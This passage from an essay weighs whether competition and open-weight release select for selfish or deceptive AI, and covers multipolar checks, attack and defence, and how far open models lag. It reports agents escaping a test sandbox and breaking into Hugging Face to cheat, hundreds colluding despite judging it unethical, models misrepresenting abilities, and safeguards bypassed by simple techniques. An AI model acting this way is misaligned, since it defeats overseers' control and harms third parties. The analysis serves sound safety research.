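A developer can decide how carefully to build a model but can't control which models other people copy. Hendrycks expects selfish models to spread, meaning models that gain at the expense of others, whether or not they have intentions. His critics mostly accept that AI meets the three conditions for natural selection, but they doubt that selection has to produce selfish models when people do the selecting.

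### Dogs evolve too

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give the most detailed reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They point out that dogs also meet the three conditions, since dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle, because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on a broad sense that includes breeding to show that AI will undergo natural selection, but his prediction of selfishness fits only a narrower sense, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

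Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. AI is still domesticated by this test, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. Developers also try to get rid of systems that deceive people or seek power, which puts such systems at a disadvantage.

A domesticated animal or AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible. Boudry and Friederich dispute only the claim that competition will produce AI that pursues its own survival or power against its makers' wishes. Their argument doesn't rule out AI that obediently harms other people. Hendrycks defines "selfish" much more broadly, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

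Boudry and Friederich discuss how breeding might fail if an AI understood what people were selecting for and hid its selfishness until it had passed their tests. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. If selection were the cause, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and responding, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no convincing reason to expect that. But a system with no wish to survive can still mislead people because misleading answers scored better in training, and breeders who can't tell it from an honest system will then favour it.

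### Where closed and open models fall

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. They apply it to AI in general, but we can also use it to compare closed and open-weight models:

| Dimension | Typical wild evolution | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Nearly exact, with rare errors | Exact | Exact |
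| Source of variation | Small random changes | Large planned changes by a few companies, and smaller ones by customers | Planned changes, mostly small, by many people |
| Where new traits come from | Parents | Mainly the company's earlier models, plus outside research and distillation | Any published model, or several merged together |
| Who can have descendants | Only special reproductive cells pass on traits | Mainly the developer's own files | Any downloaded copy |
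| Who selects | Nobody | The developer, its customers and regulators | Anyone who downloads a model |

Godfrey-Smith also asks whether small changes have small effects, and whether success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Closed and open models don't clearly differ on either point. A little fine-tuning can greatly change both kinds, and a famous maker attracts users to both.

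Open models are less like wild animals than closed models are, because of how their traits spread. In the wild, traits typically pass only from parents to offspring, so family lines stay separate. Boudry and Friederich expect companies that follow an open-source approach to exchange features especially freely, and argue that natural selection is weaker when family lines mix. But mixing can still be dangerous. Bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different bacteria, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that AI could find and add useful code in a similar way.

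Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between the evolution of AI and evolution in the wild is that people select AI systems deliberately. Open release doesn't change that, since people still choose which models to download and modify. But it lets many more people do the selecting, and none of them can withdraw a model that others want to keep. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI withdrew the update for everyone. If the company had published the updated weights, anyone who enjoyed the flattery could have kept copying them.

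Open release would be more dangerous if a published model could copy itself to new machines and keep itself running. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger people if they reproduced without supervision and competed for resources. But they think selection might not be blind even then, because intelligent machines might plan their own development.

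### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had only a verbal argument. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, he asked why someone who put the chance of doom above 80% hadn't built a formal model, as biologists and economists routinely do.

Cowen wanted any such model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He wrote that he doesn't look for ruthless staff himself, and asked how much ruthlessness people would want in machines that work for them. He also wanted the model to include people's ability to reward AIs for good results, as they do with employees, and to stop investing in systems that don't perform well.

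Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, has since built a model that includes the first of these. In it, AIs design their own successors, but people decide each AI's fitness, which is the amount of computing power it gets for producing descendants.

Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a successful AI may design poor successors. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a lasting line of copies of itself, average fitness will approach the highest level the AIs can reach. But high fitness is good for people only if people reward the right things. If an AI can gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge it, selection favours both.

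An invented example shows how people can control every decision and still get the worse system. Suppose an honest design does work worth 10, while a deceptive one does work worth 9 that looks worth 11. People allocate computing power by how valuable the work appears, so the deceptive design gets 10% more copies than the honest one in each round. Starting from equal shares, it would make up 92% of the population after 25 rounds. If people could measure the work's true value, the deceptive design's share would fall to about 7% over the same period.

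This weakens Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity, because the deceptive design spreads without starting with a selfish goal. It also shows that Cowen's first point is incomplete, because people do copy what pleases them, but that may not be good for them.

Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which AIs reproduce. That would help with faults the tests can measure, but a system can behave differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The model leaves out communication between AIs and any ability they have to adapt their designs to how people behave. It also gives every AI a single fitness value, as if people had agreed on what to reward. With open weights, each user can reward something different, so a better test at one company wouldn't bind anyone else.

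### Breeders who have to compete

Hendrycks had already answered the breeding objection in an appendix to his paper. He argues that companies under pressure breed for competitiveness, that a developer who breeds selfishness out of its agents may make them less competitive, and that other people can still build more selfish ones. He compares agents that people already depend on to the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign to be more secure.

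Open release strengthens the last two points. People who want a less constrained agent can start from a careful developer's model instead of building their own, and the developer can't withdraw the copies they use.

Boudry and Friederich reply that being competitive depends on what buyers and regulators want. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early fears that competing operators would neglect safety.

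Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate. It has so many uses that regulators can't list every possible failure in advance, and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. But they argue that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Some of those crops, including potatoes, unexpectedly turned poisonous, but breeders still chose which plants to grow.

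The comparison with airlines works best for faults that buyers notice and suffer from. It works less well when a user removes a model's safeguards and other people are harmed, or when an agent deceives its owner undetected. Boudry and Friederich are right that the three conditions don't by themselves predict selfish AI, but Hendrycks has the stronger case about hidden faults and harm to outsiders.

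Boudry and Friederich had started out disagreeing with each other about AI risk, and the work brought them closer together. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a post about the paper, writes that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries less that evolution will produce selfish AI. In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper, excerpted by The Living Library, that distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control AI reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. Boudry answered with a letter in July whose title calls AI "domesticated, not feral", according to prior probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?*

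So both sides think it matters a great deal who controls reproduction. Müller and his co-authors want human central control over it to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Nobody can have such control over a published model, so their recommendation seems to rule out publishing the weights of any AI able to evolve in the way they describe.

### Models trained to win customers and votes

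Experiments can test part of this dispute by rewarding AI for winning and checking what else changes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models were told to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who chose one message from each pair.

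El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Models trained this way beat their untrained versions in 51–56% of sales contests, 53–55% of election contests and 52–58% of social media contests. GPT-4o checked their messages for harmful content:

| Share of messages with harmful content | Qwen before training | Qwen after | Llama before training | Llama after |
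|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, though some of the false statements were minor. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing gave the number of deaths as 80, when the news article had reported at least 78.

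The paper's summary reports increases relative to low starting rates, which makes them sound larger. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6% but still appeared in fewer than five posts in a hundred. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, which came from Llama, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, which came from Qwen. This pairing didn't exaggerate the result, since Llama's own election disinformation rose by 26.2%.

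The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. The increase in harm was less consistent. When El and Zou described the simulated audience using facts such as age and income instead of life stories, misleading sales claims and populism again rose by nearly a fifth on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

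The models became more deceptive, but not necessarily because deception wins. Qwen's misleading sales claims rose by 40%, even though its pitches won barely more often. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so part of the increase could come from the training itself. The simulated audience also couldn't check claims or return products, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts.

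The experiment also trained individual models instead of letting some spread at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the growth of a single organism, and compares natural selection to people choosing which models to use, copy or ban. On that view, El and Zou showed how competitive training can change one model, but did not show which models people would then copy.

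El and Zou also came across a difference between closed and open models. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but had no comparable restriction on sales or social media. No company could reject any of the tasks for the open models, because El and Zou could train those themselves.

### Agents that go bankrupt

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) let some agents spread at the expense of others. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of money for any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another didn't penalise mistakes, but charged 1 unit for each token an agent wrote.

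Agents started with 1,000 units and left the market when they went bankrupt. The researchers replaced them with new agents, whose instructions were reworded from those of a successful agent. The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they had done, so they couldn't plan around either. For comparison, the researchers also ran populations in which they replaced two agents at random each round.

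| What decided survival | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| A charge for each token | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| Chance | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

The changes in the last row were not statistically significant. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though nothing rewarded wrong answers. Agents that used more tokens also tended to be more accurate, so reducing token use also reduced accuracy. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the agents in the final round descended from a single founder.

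Safety could suffer in the same way if it takes time or money. If an agent uses tokens to check its work or ask a person for approval, buyers who compare only prices may end up with agents that skip these steps, even though nobody wanted a less careful agent. But the market with fines supports Boudry and Friederich, because the same process produced highly accurate agents when mistakes were expensive. Real customers would also soon abandon an arithmetic service that was wrong nine times out of ten, though they might take much longer to notice that an agent had become more prone to rare accidents.

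These agents all ran on a closed model, so this kind of selection doesn't require open weights. Customers create variants whenever they write different instructions. However, Anthropic could change the model or block a customer, and nobody could impose either on people running an open model on their own machines.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe two experiments in which agents could develop strategies. In one, by Ying and colleagues, agents competed for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In the other, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game about giving to others for ten generations, and the more successful half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those running on GPT-4o. Competition therefore doesn't push every model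 in the same direction, though Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that the changes came from the models' own habits when writing new strategies.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Public records also show which open models were derived from which others. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, some nearly 40 generations removed from an original. They compared the models' listed features, such as licence, language and task, and the documents describing them.

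Models from the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did, so descendants inherit features. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other, on average, more than either resembled the parent. We would expect the opposite if changes were random, so people seem to be changing models in similar ways. This fits Boudry and Friederich's picture of deliberate breeding.

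Laufer and colleagues found several consistent trends:

- Licences became more permissive. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases of inheritance, mostly from commercial or restrictive terms towards looser ones. Some of these changes may have broken the original licence.
- Models that began with many languages tended to specialise, most often in English.
- Documentation became thinner. A parent's description was about twice as long as its offspring's, and about 30% of the descendants' descriptions included a phrase such as "automatically generated".

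The change in licences comes closest to showing that constraints weaken. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids sexual chatbots, but people often publish descendants of those models under licences with no such rule. However, a licence only sets out what users may do, so a model with a looser licence may behave exactly as its parent did. Less detailed documentation could make harmful changes harder for the next user to spot, but it isn't evidence that anyone made them.

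These trends compare parent models with their offspring, so they also don't show which models spread most. To detect selection, we would also need to know whether models with looser licences leave more descendants. The most downloaded model in the study detects explicit images, and people may well use it to moderate content.

The study didn't test how any of the models behave, so it doesn't show whether harmful traits are spreading among open models. Researchers could find out by testing related models for a trait such as willingness to deceive, and checking whether the models with more of it also have more descendants. They can do this for open models without permission, because the weights are public. For closed models, they would need the developers' help, because outsiders can't see which model descends from which or how many copies are running.

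## Whether many AI systems hold one another in check

If harmful AI systems do spread, other AI systems might still stop them from doing much damage. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly on that hope, and the companies behind the July 2026 letter relied on a similar one when they argued that defenders need open models. Bostrom describes the idea as a world of many AIs with similar abilities, built by different people in different countries for different purposes. If one escaped its owner's control, the others would restrain it. He doubts that this is a good argument for openness.

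### Rivals with no reason to protect people

AIs can compete with one another without any of them looking after people. Bostrom compares them to early modern humans, whose rivalries did little to help the other human-like species that lived alongside them. A balance between AIs might also end suddenly if one made a discovery that put it far ahead or several formed an alliance.

Bostrom describes assumptions under which many AI systems could hold one another in check. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, because each wants a machine that works for its own interests. If no AI could seize control alone or with allies, the AIs might compete to offer people good terms, much as companies compete for customers. But companies do this under a state that can enforce the law. If the AIs had no such state over them, Bostrom suggests a less attractive comparison with 17th-century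 Europe, in which the AIs are the great powers and people are the small principalities, hoping they have sided with the winner.

Many machines can also together cause a failure that none of them would have caused alone. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. He thinks that if very simple trading algorithms can fail in this way, more capable ones may fail in new ways. More trading programs of the same kind would not have helped. Regulators responded with rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. They could do so because they supervise the exchanges, whereas nobody supervises all the computers that run a published model.

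### A thousand AIs and a handful of designs

AIs can't check one another if they all go wrong together. Bostrom warns that copies of one AI, or slightly modified versions of it, might all contain the same flaw.

Suppose a country relies on 1,000 AIs for its defence, and the defence fails if more than half of them are faulty. The AIs descend in equal numbers from a few original designs. Each design has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that all its descendants inherit.

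| Separate designs | Chance that the defence fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 9 | 0.09% |

A million AIs would give the same percentages, because only the number of independent designs matters.

Open release can raise or lower the number of different designs in use. A company that would have built its own model may adapt a published one instead, as many American companies now do with Chinese models, which leaves one fewer design. But a hospital that could once choose only between a few closed models can now also choose Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi, which brings more designs into use. Distillation makes designs harder to count, because a model trained on another's outputs may pick up some of its faults. Bostrom concludes that openness probably means more developers with more similar AIs, so its net effect on diversity is unclear. He adds that if having many AIs did help,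 a single developer might manage it better, because it could keep them evenly matched. However, its AIs would probably share more flaws.

Designs seem to differ, judging by the racing game that Pham and colleagues gave to language models. A defence using several companies' models would therefore be more varied than one using many copies of the same model.

Shared flaws also help attackers. Someone who wants to deceive a published model can practise on a private copy, where nobody sees the failed attempts, and then turn the successful methods on anyone who relies on that model or a closely related one.

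### When another actor adds protection

Even if AIs are varied and reliable, whether they hold one another in check depends on the offence-defence balance. In the earlier example, 1,000 people have equally strong AIs and 50 of them attack. The other 950 can cope as long as stopping each attacker takes no more than 19 defenders. If more people get the technology and 5% of them also attack, every further hundred people add to the spare defenders when fewer than 19 are needed per attacker, and worsen the shortage when more than 19 are needed.

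That example assumes that defenders can pool their efforts and that a few successful attacks are bearable. Bostrom considers a cheap engineered microbe that would devastate the natural environment if released even once, and that nobody can afford to guard against. He expects that in a multipolar world somebody would eventually release it, through an accident, blackmail, war or a wish to end the world.

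Suppose each actor capable of making the microbe has a 0.1% chance of releasing it in a given year. With 10 such actors, the chance of a release that year is about 1%. With 1,000, it is 63%. Defenders would then have to stop 99% of the attempts to bring the chance back down to 1%.

Bostrom argues that a world without global coordination is in danger if attackers ever gain a large enough advantage in just one field, such as biology, though he doesn't predict that they will in any particular field. He therefore thinks it may be better if only a few actors have advanced AI at first, because a few can agree more easily. The arrangement he has in mind, which he calls a singleton, is any world order with one coordinated decision-making body at the top, and many people could share in running it.

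### Patches and vaccines

Software gives defenders a great advantage because once somebody has written a fix, everyone can copy it for almost nothing. The hard part is getting people to install it in time.

Suppose attackers and defenders discover the same flaw on the same day. Defenders need 10 days to write a fix, and users take another 20 to install it. Attackers need 25 days to build a working attack, so users are exposed for 5 days. Now suppose AI makes the programmers on both sides five times faster, but users still take 20 days to install the fix. The attack is ready on day 5 and the fix is installed on day 22, so users are exposed for 17 days even though AI has helped both sides equally.

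Giving defenders the AI first solves much of this problem. In the example, a head start of two weeks cuts the exposure to 3 days, and three weeks would remove it. Anthropic followed this reasoning with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai gave its security partners a shorter head start by waiting two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3. Axios reports that Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 flaws, and that it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

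Amodei thinks broad access to AI is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, whereas the open letter had argued that it favours defenders. In the statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that capable models may let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. Vaccines can't be sent out like software updates, and he says defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID vaccines into use.

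His claim that defence is slow is well supported. Researchers designed one of the COVID vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, but testing, manufacturing and delivering it took much longer. His claim about attackers is a forecast, which he presents as a worry. If weapons still require rare ingredients or years of laboratory experience, controls on suppliers would protect people even after a model's release, as the commentary in AI Frontiers argued. The testing that Amodei proposes can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but measuring how fast a country could respond will be much harder.

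The same open model could therefore make software safer while increasing the danger from AI-designed diseases. Even if defenders are coping with AI hackers, we can't infer that they could cope with such diseases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI systems took part on both sides of a real attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. Agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

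Hugging Face detected the intruders with its own AI, a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When staff tried to investigate the break-in with commercial models, the models' filters blocked them because the log of more than 17,000 events was full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the passwords and other credentials in the log inside the company.

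When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose AI had attacked it. In a later technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July and its own discovery of suspicious activity to 19 July. OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

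Supporters of openness see the case as proof that defenders need models they can run without anyone's permission. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a comment that OpenAI included in its statement. The case also suggests that a defender's AI need not be as capable as the attacker's. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, rated GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, yet it could analyse an attack by stronger models. Reading a log of a break-in is easier than carrying one out. However, GLM-5.2 only helped to reconstruct the attack after the intruders had spent a weekend inside.

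People who worry about open weights can draw the opposite lesson, because the attack showed what capable models may do when someone turns down their safeguards, and anyone can do that to an open model. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI has since let the company into a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, it might not have needed an open model, but a small organisation may not know it needs approval until someone attacks it.

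People who think the danger lies at the frontier put the most weight on the fact that the attack came from a leading closed laboratory and was driven mainly by a model the laboratory never meant to release. Restrictions on open weights would not have prevented it.

The agents did little to restrain one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate began exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At its height, more than 90% of the agents active on their message board took part, although they recognised in their written reasoning that this was unethical. Because they all ran on one company's models and were taking the same test, their behaviour supports Bostrom's warning about near-copies but doesn't show what AIs with different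 makers and owners would do.

Other developers' models have related faults. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 violated instructions when the security company Irregular tested it. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in its own hacking tests, one of them with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Similar training may therefore produce similar flaws in separately built models, which would mean there are fewer independent designs than developers. These few cases don't show how often different companies' models would fail at the same time.

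### GLM-5.3 and its safeguards

In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their tests of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that had helped Hugging Face. They found that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. According to *GLM-5.3*, a post on the Donweb blog, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

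The two models differed much more in their safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, but acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

Anthropic sells the closed models that did well in this comparison, but others had reached similar conclusions. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. CAISI had earlier called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed and found that they allowed help with building attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, whereas Claude Opus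 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

Hugging Face had benefited from that willingness. Its staff complained that commercial filters can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and a model with that limitation has to help both or refuse both. A developer can get round the problem by checking who its users are. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai planned to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.ai can enforce that rule on its own service but not on a downloaded copy.

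For an open model, then, the 64–100% figure mainly shows how little effort an attacker needs. A skilled attacker could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning even if every simple trick failed. Stronger safeguards would still stop some unskilled attackers, and it is unskilled attackers who gain the most new power from a capable model.

### Attackers nobody can watch

Attackers may value privacy more than a slightly better model. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who used the best closed models had to set up fake accounts and talk the models into helping, and that the provider still recorded everything they did. If defenders later discovered the attack, those records could reveal the criminals' methods and targets. A criminal could instead run GLM-5.2, a nearly comparable model, on private hardware and leave no such record. Saxe expects a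 black market in which sellers run open models for people who can't run their own.

One reader of the post wondered why criminals hadn't already started using DeepSeek's V4 models, which were also very capable. The reader suggested that large models are hard to run and that the companies that rent them out may monitor their customers. If so, attackers will gain real privacy only once the hardware becomes cheaper or Saxe's black market appears.

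Saxe wants defenders to adopt AI much faster, even if some attackers then get access to the best closed models too. He doesn't conclude that governments should try to take open models away. Another of his posts, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that all the evidence so far points to defenders gaining more than attackers from the best closed models. Together, the two posts make a better case for wide access to closed models, whose providers can watch for misuse, than for open weights.

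Evidence that open models have caused harm is much harder to find than evidence of what they can do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. That shows interest but not a successful attack. Lawfare reports that open models speed up the work of expert hackers but can't yet run whole campaigns by themselves. It also describes a hacker who used AI to break into at least 14 companies, but the models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are both closed.

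The most serious reported case involving open-source AI is an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. According to Axios, the security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents. But an agent is the software that directs a model, and open-source agents can run on closed models, so this is weak evidence about open weights.

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The Donweb post takes this from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. How much it does so depends on how often investigators would publicly identify the model's role in an attack. Suppose someone had put the chance that GLM-5.3 would contribute to a serious attack in that time at 50%. If investigators publicly identify the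 model in 80% of such cases, the lack of any such report should lower that estimate to 17%. If they identify it in 20%, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

The lower rate may be closer to the truth for models that attackers run privately. OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents because it had records of what they did. In the case of the 14 companies, researchers learned how the hacker had used AI because they obtained a copy of his working files from a computer he used to launch attacks. When an attacker runs an open model privately, no provider has a record to check, so investigators will usually need to find evidence like those files.

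## Whether open models take away the time a cautious leader needs

A leading developer that finds something dangerous in its newest model may want to hold the model back, fix the fault or warn the people at risk. Bostrom feared that a leader with close rivals would lose the chance to pause. Open models that are close enough behind could take that chance away even if the leader publishes nothing.

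### How far behind open models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Researchers gave both kinds of model the same tests and, for each open model, looked for a closed one that did about as well. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, the easiest needing some technical background and the hardest more than ten years' experience in security. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the other tests, a model had to attack a simulated company network by itself. The main network has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to break into, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude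 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI puts less weight on the seven-month figure because it is based on only a few simulated networks. A model that has the hacking skills can also get stuck in a long attack because it loses track of its plan. The researchers didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

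CAISI, the American government's testing body, got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but put its overall ability level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The six-month gap is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023. Raschka's comparison from December 2026, the newest, put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the leader. These groups used different tests, so we can't conclude that the lag has halved. AISI's two measurements are better evidence that it has narrowed, though their ranges overlap and the later one is based on two open models.

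A single figure also hides large differences between skills. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest closed model in its tables, which had come out in April:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on part of the Chrome browser | 21% | 57% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39% | 66% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42% | 80% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 93% |
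| School competition mathematics | 99% | 99.5% |

Both models got nearly everything right in the last two rows, so those tests can't show how far apart the models are. The programming test in the third row is private, so it is harder for developers to prepare for. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that CAISI wrote. Developers can also catch up faster in the skills they choose to train.

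AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Roughly four or five months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which built working attacks about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. But Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security tasks, so open models may take longer to catch up in other skills.

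All these figures measure the lag from the day a closed model is released, although its developer had it earlier. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open developer finishes and publishes an equally capable one in August. The measured lag is four months, but the company had a model that capable seven months before anyone could download one. OpenAI's research prototype, which carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face, shows that laboratories do run stronger models internally than they have released. Faster progress can also widen the gap in ability. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lag covers as much progress as a year once did.

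### How much time a lead buys

Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). For example, if a leader that is six months ahead stops, a follower moving at normal speed catches up in six months. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower needs 12 months, during which the leader makes six months' worth of normal progress. The leader gains six months of extra time either way, but slowing down more uses up the lead sooner.

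However, the follower may also slow down when the leader stops, if it depends on the leader's work. If half of the follower's speed comes from copying, a leader that stops with a six-month lead has 12 months before the follower catches up. More generally, if a share *a* of the follower's progress would continue without the leader, a lead of *L* months gives the leader *L*/*a* months. A follower that could only copy would never overtake the leader.

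How long a frontier company can pause without losing its lead depends on its closest rival, which is usually another closed company. Suppose one closed rival is a month behind and the best open developer is six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the closed rival catches up in a month. If both closed companies pause, the leader has six months before the open developer catches up. Open models therefore make little difference to a company deciding alone, but they limit how much time closed companies can gain by agreeing to pause together.

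Six months is plenty for some purposes. Z.ai allowed two weeks for checks on GLM-5.3 before publishing the model's weights, and a few weeks' warning can let software companies fix serious flaws. Making much more capable AI reliably do what people intend could take far longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Speaking to ChinaTalk in February 2025, he imagined that American companies with a two-year lead over China might spend six months of it on safety. The same share of a six-month lead would be about six weeks.

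Bauschard questions why a leader can't safely fall behind for a while. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but says Amodei doesn't explain how a slightly better model would give China military dominance. Drones require minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as AI, and the next release may reverse a small lead in AI. If he is right, democracies could slow down by more than their lead without disaster. He also warns that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it expected the United States to gain a lasting advantage. A long lead might then provide less safety than the calculation implies.

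### What keeps open developers behind

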